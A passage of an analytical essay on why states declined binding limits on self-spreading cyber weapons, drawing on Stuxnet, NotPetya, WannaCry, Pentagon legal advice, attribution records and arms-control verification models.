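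Discovery did not completely ruin Stuxnet. Falliere and colleagues thought the attackers had probably finished their initial attack by then, and Zetter reports that the news made Iranian engineers distrust their own equipment. A state that needs a weapon to work only once, or that wants its enemy to worry, may not mind if the worm is discovered afterwards. Discovery would matter much more to an agency that wants to keep reading someone's mail for years.

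Once a worm is released, other people can study it. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. The practical danger is limited because the payload fits one particular plant and the Windows flaws are old. The design doesn't have these limits, and anyone can now read it in a convenient form.

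EternalBlue is the more serious case of reuse, but it is a poor argument against worms in particular because, as far as anyone knows, the NSA used it for ordinary break-ins. The NSA has never publicly acknowledged the exploit, though former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Somebody then stole or leaked it, and other people put it into worms. A ban on self-spreading code would have made WannaCry and NotPetya illegal, but the NSA would still have been free to build, use and hoard the exploit that helped make both so destructive.

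A state that releases self-spreading code also risks hitting itself. Lin notes that such code is most dangerous where computers are alike, because one program can then affect all of them, and much of the world runs the same few operating systems. Rogers (2010), in *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a US Air War College student paper that argues against a cyber arms treaty, makes a related point about imprecise tools in general. An attack on American infrastructure could upset financial markets everywhere, including in the country that launched it. The risk should matter less to North Korea, which has few computers on the internet, than to the United States or China. The countries with the most to offer in a treaty may therefore also have had the strongest reasons of their own to avoid unlimited worms.

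### How much states rely on worms

No government publishes how many cyber operations it carries out or how many use self-spreading code. The closest available figures come from secret US budget documents that Edward Snowden leaked and the *Washington Post* described in 2013. American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The NSA had planted spying software in 68,975 machines but, even with a staff of 1,870, could make full use of only 8,448.

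The NSA addressed its shortage of operators with TURBINE, a system that could manage very large numbers of planted programs automatically. TURBINE automated the work that comes after a break-in, and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that the planted programs had to spread by themselves. These figures are 15 years old and cover one country, but they describe the offensive cyber program that probably had the most money.

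Other states have also found ways to reach many computers without a worm. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update from the American software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then chose roughly a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies to break into further. The Chinese hackers whom US officials call Volt Typhoon entered American power and water companies largely by using legitimate accounts and tools already on the system. Zetter warned Congress that such a foothold resembles spying at first but could later be used for sabotage.

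This helps explain why targeted intrusions are so attractive. Rogers observes that the access a hacker needs to copy files is often enough to destroy them too. A worm's makers have to choose between the two before releasing it, but a government that breaks in quietly can do either for as long as nobody notices.

Worms are therefore probably a small part of states' cyber operations, though the public record may understate their use. Researchers find the worms that spread too far, and they found fast16 only because a copy turned up in a public database and its name was on a leaked list. A worm that stays inside one laboratory and then deletes itself may never be counted.

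A narrow ban on worms would probably have restricted the major powers much less than a general ban on cyber weapons. The NSA could have kept nearly all of the spying described in the budget documents, Russia could have carried out the SolarWinds operation, and China could have entered the power companies. The ban would mainly have hindered attacks on isolated networks, where Stuxnet, Agent.btz and Fanny had no easy substitute. A human agent can do some of the same work, as the Dutch mole did, but agents are scarce and can get caught.

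The wording of a ban would also have affected how much states had to give up. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers used a program that ESET named HermeticWizard to spread a disk wiper through the local networks of Ukrainian organisations. ESET did not link it to any known group at the time. A ban on all self-copying code would have covered HermeticWizard and fast16. A ban only on code that can leave the target's network would have allowed both, provided their limits on spreading worked. States would have given up less under the narrower ban, but "network" is hard to define. NotPetya also spread over private company connections, some of which ran from Odesa to Copenhagen.

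### Limits that states set for themselves

Stuxnet had several built-in limits besides its selective payload. Falliere and colleagues found that a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, that the worm could spread over networks only locally, and that it would stop infecting new machines after 24 June 2012. Richard Clarke, the former White House adviser, told *Smithsonian* magazine in 2012 that the worm looked as if Washington lawyers had overseen the writing. The limits on the payload seem to have worked, since nobody has reported wrecked equipment at other plants. The limits on spreading did not. Although each stick could infect only three computers, each of those could infect other sticks, and Zetter writes that the worm crashed some of the outside computers it reached.

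Kaspersky discovered Flame, a large spying program, in the Middle East in 2012, and American officials linked it to the same campaign against Iran. Flame could copy itself, but only on an operator's command. This kept most of the benefit of spreading, though Flame could not spread in places where no operator could contact it.

It is hard to tell from code alone why a programmer put in a limit. A worm that stays in one building harms fewer strangers, but a security company is also less likely to obtain a copy. fast16 avoided computers with security software, which looks like an attempt only at concealment. Secrecy can lead to much the same limits as concern for civilians, but only while the attacker wants to stay hidden. NotPetya displayed a message on every screen, so secrecy gave its makers no reason to limit it.

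Some governments have adopted policies to restrain their own cyber operations. A secret US directive of 2012, which Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage to property. The Trump administration replaced it in 2018 with a classified policy that gave the military more freedom. Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive operations, published principles in 2023 that promised it would be accountable, precise and calibrated. Neither the 2012 directive nor the British principles rule out self-spreading code, and outsiders cannot check whether a particular operation complied with them.

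In 2011 Russia's defence ministry also published principles for the armed forces' activities in the "information space", which included limiting the indiscriminate use of information weapons. According to the US indictment, Russian military officers released NotPetya in 2017.

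## Did states refuse limits because they valued these tools?

The state-interest explanation depends on three claims: that the major powers had offensive cyber tools or expected to get them, that they valued those tools more than the protection a treaty offered, and that they refused limits for that reason. Even if the first two are true, a government could have refused for another reason, such as a belief that everyone else would cheat. Most of the documents available to test these claims are American, because the comparable Russian and Chinese papers remain largely secret.

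### American plans before the first known worms

The United States was resisting limits years before the first known state worm, but it already had plans for offensive operations. In October 1998, the month Russia's ambassador urged a UN committee to act, the Pentagon published a doctrine for information operations with a chapter on offence. According to Nextgov's *DOD faces infowar controls*, a news report from the following January, the doctrine's aims included affecting critical infrastructure and disrupting research on weapons of mass destruction. If fast16 was American, as Schneier thinks probable, the United States used it to disrupt such research about seven years later.

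The United States used some of its new capabilities against Serbia in 1999. *Weapons like to Lightning*, a chapter by Smith and Lederman in a US Naval War College volume, quotes the country's top general, Henry Shelton, confirming this. The results seem to have been modest. The Pentagon's review found that poor planning had delayed the campaign, and the attacks that confused Serbian air defences apparently came from jamming aircraft, not computer networks. Chinese officers had ambitions too. The chapter cites a November 1999 article in the Chinese military's newspaper whose author expected the country to need a separate "net force".

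By July 2004, President George W. Bush had signed a directive that called the riskiest missions "sensitive offensive cyber operations". The term appears in a footnote to the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, the secret 2012 directive that replaced Bush's.

None of this shows that anyone in Washington was thinking about worms in 1998, so the state-interest explanation holds for that year only if "tools" means offensive cyber tools in general, including some that were only planned.

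### The Pentagon lawyers' advice of 1999

The Department of Defense's *An Assessment of International Legal Issues in Information Operations* (1999), a guide to what international law allowed, gives the fullest official reasoning from the time. The department's general counsel issued it in May, with contributions from lawyers for the armed services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the NSA. The lawyers who wrote it therefore worked for the people who would use the tools.

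The lawyers saw American interests on both sides. They wrote of an "obvious military interest" in being able to interfere with an adversary's information systems and protect one's own. Such operations were relatively cheap, needed fewer bases abroad than conventional weapons, and put fewer soldiers and bystanders at risk. They might also keep a dispute from escalating. But the United States relied on advanced information systems more than any other nation, which made it the most vulnerable to attack. The lawyers asked whether an effective ban on certain types of operations might serve the country best in the long term. They left the question open and noted that the government had not yet made basic decisions about its interests.

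The lawyers also considered whether a treaty was feasible, and expected little enthusiasm for one any time soon. There were many possible targets, methods and attackers, and American agencies had trouble agreeing even among themselves on what counted as information warfare. In their closing observations, the lawyers saw "no particularly good reason" for the United States to support talks on new treaty obligations in most of the relevant areas of law.

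In context, that phrase is closer to a judgement that a treaty was impractical and that the Pentagon did not need one. It sounds like a decision to protect a weapon only when read alone. The lawyers had found no "show-stoppers" in international law for the operations the department was then planning. A treaty would therefore have helped the Pentagon only by restraining its enemies, and the lawyers thought that unlikely.

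By May 1999 the United States had told other governments that it was premature to discuss an agreement, although, according to the lawyers, it had not yet decided where its own interests lay. Officials may therefore have refused in order to keep the choice open, rather than because they had compared their tools with the protection of a treaty and preferred the tools. That is still self-interest, but a weaker kind than the state-interest explanation describes. In November, after the war over Kosovo, the Department of Defense issued a second edition of the lawyers' paper with almost the same advice.

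A chapter on foreign criminal law shows more clearly what the lawyers wanted to protect. Suppose an American soldier at a base in an allied country breaks into a computer on orders. American law does not punish the soldier, because commanders would give such an order only if the law allowed it. If the host country has a good law against hacking, the act is a crime only there. Many of the 103 agreements that governed American troops abroad at the end of 1998 let only the host country prosecute in such a case. The lawyers thought a trial very unlikely, because commanders who saw the risk would not give the order. For them, the problem was that the host's law would prevent operations that American forces would otherwise carry out.

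The lawyers concluded that as the United States encouraged other governments to pass effective laws on computer crime, it needed to make sure those laws exempted American forces stationed there. It had already needed exemptions or special procedures for its soldiers to keep anti-personnel mines in several NATO countries that had made possessing them a crime. A host country's computer crime law might forbid transmitting "malicious logic", a military term for hostile code. The term would cover worms, though the lawyers did not single them out.

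This is better evidence than the passage on treaties that the Pentagon valued its tools, because the lawyers accepted that a rule was useful and wanted it to bind everyone except their own forces. But military lawyers are supposed to protect their forces' freedom of action, and asking for an exemption from an ally's law does not show that the government would have rejected a mutual ban.

The lawyers also thought that early uses of the new tools would shape the law, as had happened with satellites and aircraft. The first satellites looked harmless and no country could interfere with them, so states quickly accepted that anyone may fly them over anyone else's territory. Aircraft developed during the First World War, when they bombed cities, and states gave themselves strict control over their airspace. The lawyers expected attempts to prohibit information operations if governments came to see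 them as a revolutionary threat, and they advised leaders to consider this when deciding whether to use them. A military that wanted to keep the tools therefore had a reason to avoid using them in alarming ways.

### The reply to Russia

To show that the value of the tools caused the refusal, one would need to know how officials arrived at it. The closest public evidence concerns a study from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military. Molander, Wilson and colleagues (1998), in *Strategic Information Warfare Rising*, set out to give the Pentagon a common strategy for attacks on the computer systems that societies depend on. Nextgov listed the four futures they considered plausible and potentially desirable:

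- The United States is supreme in both attack and defence.
- A small club of capable states agrees not to strike first.
- Defence dominates, and an international regime like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons controls the spread of the tools.
- Attacks do only modest damage and victims recover fast, which would leave little for a treaty to do.

Roger Molander told Nextgov that a task force drafting the American response to Russia had used the study. The task force's members had therefore probably seen arms control described as one possible good outcome, alongside American supremacy. Nothing public shows which they preferred. Molander said the Pentagon was divided, that some people there thought the spread of such warfare would leave the United States worse off, and that many opposed any attack on infrastructure through computers. The Pentagon declined to comment.

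People with no weapons to protect could also reject Russia's proposal. John Pike, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, a private organisation, told the same reporter that the proposal was "pointless and hopeless". His main reason was that arms control needs objects large enough to count and inspect, and the only objects here would be copies of computer viruses. Officials could have rejected the proposal for the same reason.

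### What the tools were worth by 2012

Later documents leave much less doubt that the United States valued its offensive tools. In the 2012 directive, President Barack Obama declared an "abiding interest" in using cyberspace to collect intelligence and to deter or defeat adversaries in peace, crisis or war. He ordered agencies to identify potential targets of national importance where cyberattacks compared well with other instruments of power, and to maintain the capabilities for such attacks. The directive said that an attack might take considerable time and effort to prepare if access and tools for the target did not already exist. A ban on developing the tools in peacetime would have prevented agencies from having them ready in advance.

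By then officials could also point to a success. According to *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018), a book on American offensive cyber operations, many people credit Stuxnet with slowing Iran's progress toward a nuclear weapon.

The directive also contained restraints. Its drafters recognised that even subtle operations could have effects far from the target. It required the government to get consent from any country where it expected effects, except for approved military action, self-defence and cases that the president judged necessary. After the leak, a National Security Council spokeswoman defended the policy in the Los Angeles Times' *Obama orders list of foreign cyber-targets* (2013), saying that the government would take the least action necessary and preferred network defence and law enforcement. Critics complained that the approval process delayed operations. The Trump administration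 replaced it with a much quicker one, and WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* reports that a White House official was pleased with the results.

The directive came 14 years after Russia's first proposal, so it helps explain why the United States kept refusing limits but not why it first refused them.

### Why a refusal does not reveal its reason

A simplified calculation can show why it is so hard to infer a motive from a refusal. It is only an illustration and does not come from any government's papers. Suppose a state accepts a limit when

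p × H > V + T

H is the harm the state expects from other parties' code, and p is the share of that harm the treaty would remove. V is the value of the state's own tools, which it would have to give up, and T is the loss from being inspected. Suppose H is 10, V is 4 and T is 1, in any unit, such as billions of dollars a year. The state would then lose 5 (V + T) under the treaty, so it accepts only if the treaty would remove more than half of the expected harm (p > 0.5).

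Now suppose officials expect the treaty to remove only 40 percent of the harm. The state refuses, but several different changes would reverse its answer:

| Case | Benefit (p × H) | Cost (V + T) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0.4, H = 10, V = 4, T = 1 | 4 | 5 | Refuse |
| The state's own tools are worth half as much: V = 2 | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| The treaty works better: p = 0.6 | 6 | 5 | Accept |
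| Attacks do more harm: H = 15 | 6 | 5 | Accept |
| Inspections cost nothing: T = 0 | 4 | 4 | Refuse |

An observer who sees only that a state refused limits cannot tell whether it values its weapons highly, expects others to cheat or suffers little from attacks. With the starting numbers, all three explanations are correct, because a large enough change in the value of the weapons, the expected cheating or the harm from attacks would have led the state to accept limits.

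If the treaty would do very little, a state will refuse it whatever its tools are worth. At p = 0.05 the benefit is only 0.5, less than the burden of inspections alone, which is 1, so the state refuses even if it has no tools of its own. This was roughly Pike's view of the Russian proposal. The state-interest explanation therefore works only if officials thought a treaty could do some good. The Pentagon's lawyers took that possibility seriously enough to ask about it, but they did not estimate how much protection a ban would give. Smith and Lederman point out that a treaty limiting only states does nothing about terrorists and private hackers, which puts a ceiling on p.

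The value of the tools also depends on what the treaty covers. In Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)*, Lin argues that intruders use the same techniques to steal data as to destroy it, so a state that accepted limits on destructive tools would have to limit its spying too. He thinks it highly unlikely that any nation would agree to this. By this argument, the value of the tools covered by a general cyber treaty includes the value of much of a country's electronic espionage. That value would be far smaller for a treaty on self-spreading code alone, because states seem to do most of their spying without worms.

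Lin also doubts that the logic of nuclear arms control applies to cyber weapons. The nuclear powers built more weapons because their rivals did, but a state collects unrepaired software flaws regardless of how many its rivals have. If that is right, a rival's promise to cut its stockpile gives a state less reason to cut its own than it would with nuclear weapons.

Inspection does more harm to a state that has something to hide. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, wrote in a 2011 essay that states keep cyber weapons secret because knowing about a weapon helps others defend against it, and because details of how a state attacks reveal much about how it spies. *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation* (Glennon 2013) quotes the passage and adds that secrecy leaves each state guessing about what it would give up relative to its rivals. An inspector who saw the tools could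 ruin them. The difficulty of verification is therefore partly a consequence of how much states value their tools, though it is usually treated as a rival to the state-interest explanation.

Neither scholar treats the value of the tools as the whole explanation. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his essay, Goldsmith thought three obstacles together made a treaty unfeasible: the clash of national interests over regulating electronic communications, the deep constraints the United States would have to accept in return for any benefit, and verification. Glennon thought the benefits of cyber weapons were "strong reasons" not to bargain them away, at least while attacks remained gradual and hard to trace, but he considered the difficulty of attribution the most important factor.

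The constraints Goldsmith had in mind went beyond weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Let's Wage Cyber Warfare* (2010) summarises an earlier essay in which he called the United States a major source of cyberattacks, with some of the largest networks of hijacked computers and a government that supported activists who got around censorship abroad. He thought enforcing a treaty at home would require "extensive and intrusive" regulation of private networks. A government could find these constraints too burdensome even if it had no cyber weapons.

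Valuing these tools does not have to lead a state to refuse limits. Goldsmith later wrote that he would prefer the United States to exploit its offensive advantages. But he doubted that it could do so and also get what it wanted from other countries, and he thought mutual forbearance was worth exploring.

### Binding law for hackers, voluntary norms for states

The rules that states accepted are more informative than their refusals. The United States and its allies joined a binding convention on private hacking but have kept the peacetime norms for states' own operations voluntary. The Pentagon's lawyers made the same distinction in 1999, when they advised against new treaty talks. Their main exception was cooperation against crime, which they wanted the government to keep supporting strongly.

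The binding rules leave room for governments' own operations. The Convention on Cybercrime covers only acts "without right", and the Pentagon's lawyers wanted foreign hacking laws to exempt American forces. In the 2012 directive, the White House defined malicious cyber activity as harmful acts "other than those authorized by or in accordance with U.S. law". Under that definition, an intrusion by an American agency with legal authority was not malicious, even if the same intrusion by a foreign agency could be. V in the inequality is close to zero for such a law, because a government that accepts it gives up none of its own tools.

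The best evidence for the state-interest explanation is that states made binding law about private hackers but not about their own self-spreading code. Some of the rival explanations apply to both, because private hackers are also hard to trace and use the same privately owned networks. These difficulties did not prevent binding law about private hackers, so neither one rules out every binding rule.

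The comparison is imperfect, however, because enforcing a criminal law does not require a state to let foreign officials search its intelligence agency's servers. T is therefore also close to zero, and the contrast alone cannot show whether governments were protecting their weapons or avoiding inspection. Criminal law is also useful even if police catch only one hacker in ten, whereas a country that gives up its weapons may be worse off if its main rival secretly keeps its own.

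A better test would be whether states accept a binding rule without inspections, like the ban on biological weapons. States could create such a rule by making the norm on critical infrastructure binding without changing its terms, but the United States accepts that norm only as voluntary.

One possible reason is that the government wants to keep the option of breaking the norm. James Van de Velde, who served on American arms control negotiating teams under President George H. W. Bush, objected even to the voluntary norm in *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*, published in The Cipher Brief. He argued that attackers have to place their tools in an enemy's systems before a crisis begins. He expected Russia to do so secretly despite the norm while the State Department insisted that the United States comply, so the United States would lose both offensive capabilities and espionage.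 His argument comes very close to the state-interest explanation, but he was writing for himself and against American policy. The government endorsed the norm anyway, so it evidently did not consider a political promise as harmful as he did.

It may also have seen no benefit in a legally binding version. A more recent article in Lawfare expresses doubt that binding rules would improve compliance, because states that routinely violate political commitments also violate treaties. This explains why a government might not bother to negotiate, but it is a less convincing reason to actively oppose talks, unless the government expects to obey rules that others ignore or worries about what else would end up in the text. Russia had proposed a draft convention, so American diplomats had grounds to worry about the text.

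Ford did not cite the value of American tools as a reason for rejecting arms control in 2020, but a public paper would be unlikely to do so. He did explain that voluntary norms were useful to the United States because a government can punish irresponsible behaviour, and so perhaps deter it, only once others understand what responsible behaviour is. The norms therefore helped the United States condemn Russian and Chinese attacks without giving anyone a new legal claim against American operations.

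Governments also consider their own interests when the subject is crime. The William J. Perry Center's *Cyberlawfare* advises the United States to stay out of the UN's new cybercrime convention because China and Russia could use the treaty's provisions on legal cooperation as cover for spying.

### Russia and the states without arsenals

Russia looks like a counterexample to the explanation that states refused limits because they valued their cyber tools. It proposed limits and, according to US prosecutors, later released NotPetya.

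Russia may have been behind the United States in 1998 and wanted to hold it back. Nextgov reported that a spokesman for Russia's UN delegation denied that the American lead had prompted the resolution, but the delegation would have had reason to deny this whether or not it was true.

Or Russia may never have intended to comply. *A Cybersecurity Treaty?*, a 2011 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that deniable weapons favour states that negotiate in public while quietly keeping the ability to break the treaty, so the treaty binds only the states that take it seriously. In the inequality, a state that plans to cheat does not give up V. With the numbers above, it would sign if the treaty removed more than a tenth of the harm, while a state that intended to comply would need more than half.

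These answers preserve the state-interest explanation but make it harder to test. If refusing a ban is evidence that a state values its tools, and proposing one is evidence that it values them and means to cheat, nothing a state does could count against the explanation. A testable version would predict, for instance, that support for a ban fades as a state's own arsenal grows. Russia's shift from asking about a prohibition in 1998 to mostly regulating use in 2023 is only weak support for that prediction, because Russia dropped the prohibition within six weeks of proposing it, too soon for its arsenal to have grown much.

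The Pentagon's lawyers wrote that nations without a new military capability have a strong incentive to ban it if they expect a few rich states to dominate. Smith and Lederman agree that a treaty would serve less advanced countries by holding back the United States. But they add that negotiators could set the limits above what advanced states already have, as some arms control agreements do, and that the United States might gain from a treaty because its economy depends heavily on computers.

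Whether a country valued these tools does not predict very well whether it supported Russia. In notes to the second edition, the Department of Defense recorded the replies that ten governments had sent to the UN by August 1999. Apart from Russia, only Belarus and Cuba supported developing legal principles that went beyond cooperation against crime and terrorism. Britain joined the United States in calling such principles premature. Brunei, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia also replied without supporting them. None of these four was known for an offensive cyber program, and all should have gained from restraining the countries that had one. A country's friendship with Washington or Moscow would have predicted its answer at least as well as whether it had cyber weapons.

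Later agreements also do not divide simply between strong and weak states. For a master's thesis, *An Analysis Of International Agreements Over Cybersecurity*, Ashbaugh (2018) collected more than 350 of them. Among authoritarian governments, the technically capable ones often joined agreements that limit activities, while the less capable ones focused on agreements about crime. Ashbaugh also found that governments think about cybersecurity in terms of relative advantage and hesitate to make agreements with competitors even on incident response, which would not require them to give up any weapons.

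## Could violations have been traced and compliance checked?

A government may be willing to give up a weapon and still refuse a treaty because it expects its rivals to cheat. People who make this argument about cyber weapons often confuse attribution, which identifies the attacker after an attack, with verification, which checks compliance and can start long before one. Success at one does not bring success at the other. American prosecutors eventually traced NotPetya to named Russian officers, but that gave nobody a way to find the worm on those officers' computers before the attack.

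A treaty that banned building worms would need a way to check that states were complying, while a ban on releasing them would depend mostly on tracing a worm to the state that released it.

### Who named the authors of the major worms

In 2013 the legal scholar Michael Glennon called the difficulty of attribution the most important obstacle to a cyber treaty. The record up to then gave him good grounds:

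| Worm | First noticed | Who publicly named an author | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | November 1988 | The *New York Times*, within days: Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student | A jury convicted him in 1990 |
| Slammer | January 2003 | Nobody | Author unknown |
| Conficker | November 2008 | Nobody conclusively; investigators came to suspect criminals in Ukraine | No conviction for writing it |
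| Stuxnet | June 2010 | An Iranian official in April 2011 and the *New York Times* in June 2012, on the word of unnamed officials: the United States and Israel | Most specialists accept it; neither government has formally admitted it |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | A British minister in October 2017 and the US government in December: North Korea | US charges in 2018 but no trial; North Korea denies it |
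| NotPetya | June 2017 | Ukraine within a week, Britain and the United States in February 2018: Russia | US charges in 2020 but no trial; Russia denies it |

The oldest case was also solved the quickest, with little technical skill, because a friend of Morris's phoned the newspaper anonymously and let slip his initials. German police caught the student who wrote the Sasser worm about a week after its release in 2004 because acquaintances of his had asked Microsoft about a reward. Nobody seems to have informed on the people who wrote Slammer or Conficker, and better forensic methods have not identified them since.

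From about 2014, governments more often accused other governments openly and fairly soon after an attack. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In December it blamed North Korea for an attack on the film studio Sony Pictures, less than four weeks after the attack became public. By contrast, the head of Iran's civil defence organisation accused the United States and Israel over Stuxnet in April 2011, ten months after its discovery, and journalists did not find officials who would confirm it anonymously until June 2012. Pleil (2024), in *Don’t sanction cyberweapons — sanction how they’re used*, describes attribution as "increasingly feasible", although people once considered it too complex.

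Six worms are too few to establish a trend. The two from 2017 did so much damage that several countries' agencies investigated them, and a quieter worm would not get that attention. fast16 went unexplained for two decades and still has no confirmed author. But the change is large enough for a rough test. If the difficulty of tracing attacks had been the main obstacle to a binding rule, the countries that became best at tracing them should have grown more interested in one. The United States was naming foreign officers in indictments by 2014, but in July 2026 it still refused any new binding obligation.

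Difficult attribution therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of one, because a second obstacle may have remained when attribution became easier. Better attribution may also have made a treaty less attractive to Washington, which could now accuse and sanction its rivals under the voluntary norms without accepting any legal limit itself.

### Private certainty and public proof

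Governments may have become better at working out for themselves who attacked them, but a treaty needs proof that other governments will accept. An article on the political science site Good Authority explains the difference. Investigators may trace an attack to an address in China and still not know whether the hackers worked for the government or for themselves. A victim that is fairly sure of the answer may be unable to prove it, and if it retaliates, other states may condemn it as the aggressor. Even solid evidence may have to stay secret, since publishing it would help attackers avoid detection next time.

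In the Sony case, many outside specialists found the FBI's public evidence against North Korea thin. In January 2015 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years earlier, and that what it collected there had helped persuade President Obama that North Korea was responsible. The government could not share that evidence with outsiders without exposing an intelligence operation.

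A state that detects a treaty violation has to persuade the other parties that it happened, and many of them cannot investigate for themselves, as Borghard and Lonergan (2018) point out in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* An attacker can also plant false evidence. Olympic Destroyer, a self-spreading program that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained a forged trace pointing to North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky exposed the forgery within weeks, and US prosecutors later charged Russian officers, but in the meantime a government that wanted to doubt the accusation against Russia could cite the forged trace.

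Even so, governments have become better able to prove what they know about who launched an attack. When the United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018, it published a long affidavit linking WannaCry to accounts and code from earlier attacks, including the one on Sony. Any government can read that evidence, although no court has tested it because the defendant has never appeared.

Supporters of a treaty argue that attribution should be a reason to have one. They propose a joint body that would collect and analyse evidence for all the parties, modelled on the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban, which sends its data to a centre in Vienna that also serves countries with no seismologists of their own. The body would give small states investigations they could not afford themselves, and large states would benefit because others would be more likely to believe its findings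 than theirs. Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* also describes proposals for a global consortium of non-governmental experts with a transparent, standard method, and reports that these proposals have gained little political support.

Treaty supporters also question how fast attribution has to be. A government that wants to strike back during an attack needs an answer within hours. A treaty body deciding on sanctions could wait for months, and both of the 2017 worms were attributed quickly enough for that. Borghard and Lonergan would object that punishment deters less the longer it takes. That is probably true, but criminal courts are also slow and still deter some people.

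### What an inspector would have to do

Verification has improved much less. Suppose two countries agree to destroy their worms, and one sends an inspector to the other's cyber command.

Inspectors would first have to know where to look. A few skilled people with ordinary computers can write a worm in any office, whereas enriching uranium takes a large building with unusual equipment. Borghard and Lonergan conclude that a government would have to open all its networks to inspection. Roguski (2021) agrees in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* and adds that no state would accept this. Even inspecting every government network would miss a contractor's laptop that never connects to one.

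Next the inspector has to recognise a worm. A file that copies itself to other machines is suspicious, but companies use legitimate programs to install software on thousands of computers at once, and security testers keep exploits to check their clients' defences. A cautious government could also store the parts of a worm separately and assemble them the day before use. To tell a worm from legitimate software, the inspector has to read the code and work out what it does.

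The host government most fears letting an inspector read the code, because the inspector's government could then repair the flaw that the weapon depends on. If it also told the software's maker, the weapon would stop working almost everywhere, and the host's spies might lose a flaw they were using for ordinary break-ins. Roguski cites 2016 testimony by the head of US Cyber Command for an estimate that governments with disclosure policies report only about 90 percent of the flaws they find. They presumably keep the rest for national security, and those are the flaws an inspector would be asking to see.

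Pleil notes that deleting code from one device does not prove that it is gone, because a copy may survive on a backup system or elsewhere on the internet. An inspector who watches the host delete a worm therefore cannot confirm that it has been destroyed. The programmers also remember how they wrote it, so the country may be able to replace it in an afternoon, without the factories and years it would need to replace scrapped missiles.

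The superpowers used satellites to check on one another without inspectors, but Borghard and Lonergan explain why this approach would not work for code. A satellite only takes pictures, while a spy has to break into a foreign military network to see what is on it. The country that discovers the intruder can't tell whether the purpose is to check compliance, steal secrets or prepare an attack, so trying to verify the treaty could start the conflict that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

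### Four obstacles, and how many apply to worms

Borghard and Lonergan, who were research fellows at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, count monitoring as one of four obstacles to cyber arms control. The others are measuring each side's strength, predicting what new technology will do, and enforcing the agreement. They were writing about cyber weapons in general, and the four obstacles do not apply equally to a narrow rule on self-spreading code.

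Negotiators need to measure each side's strength to set limits, such as a number of warheads that leaves both sides roughly equal. Nobody can count cyber weapons that way, because they can be copied freely and many work against only one target. A complete ban on worms would not need a count, but a government would still want to know whether it was giving up more than its rival.

A rule based on code's ability to copy itself from machine to machine would also depend less on predicting new methods of attack. That ability has defined worms since 1988, and such a rule would have covered every case in the table. Borghard and Lonergan warn that methods of attack change so quickly that an agreement might be outdated almost as soon as it is signed, which is a serious objection to a treaty that lists particular tools. States have already agreed on a definition based on what code does. In 2013 the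 Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list and defined it by its function. This suggests that governments can define malicious code when the definition restricts what companies sell abroad, so a shortage of definitions is at best a partial excuse. Roguski doubts that governments would accept a similar definition for limits on themselves, because they rely on the same intrusions for police work and spying.

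The difficulty of enforcing rules applies fully to self-spreading code. A victim has to find a proportionate punishment, which Borghard and Lonergan think is awkward when the damage exists only on computers and the available penalties are physical. By the time anyone notices the violation, the victim may also lack the access it would need to respond in kind.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

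Verifying arms agreements was a problem before computers existed. States could save money by agreeing to have fewer weapons, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely do because the inspections needed to allay fears of secret cheating would reveal too much. A deal needs enough transparency to expose cheating, and enough secrecy to keep the inspecting side from learning how to defeat the side it inspects. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states don't reach a deal.

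They express the argument as a model with two states, one of which might arm in secret. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it sets the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is if its secret arming succeeds than if it is punished. Arming costs k and succeeds in any one round with probability λ. The other side's own intelligence detects it with probability τ. δ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

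With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 5.5 and k = 0.1, the temptation to cheat is 0.89. If spies and satellites have a 40 percent chance of detecting the cheating, the cheater's expected loss is 0.94 and the deal holds. At 10 percent, the expected loss is only 0.50 and the deal fails. The minimum chance of detection needed with these numbers is about 37 percent. Satellites could exceed that for missile silos, but a team writing code in an ordinary office is much harder to detect.

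Inspections would raise the chance of detecting cheating. But the inspecting side might also learn so much that it could gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, and it would then break the deal itself. In the previous section's inequality, secret cheating lowers p, the share of the harm that a treaty removes, and what inspectors learn raises T, the loss from being inspected.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq's weapons programs, the interwar great powers, and the Cold War, so applying it to code is an extension. Their model assumes that successful arming becomes known at once because the state wants to use its new strength in negotiations. This assumption fits code badly, since a state with a new worm has good reason to keep it secret: showing the weapon would ruin it. Other states are therefore less likely to discover the cheating, although the cheater also gets less bargaining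 power from a weapon it can't show.

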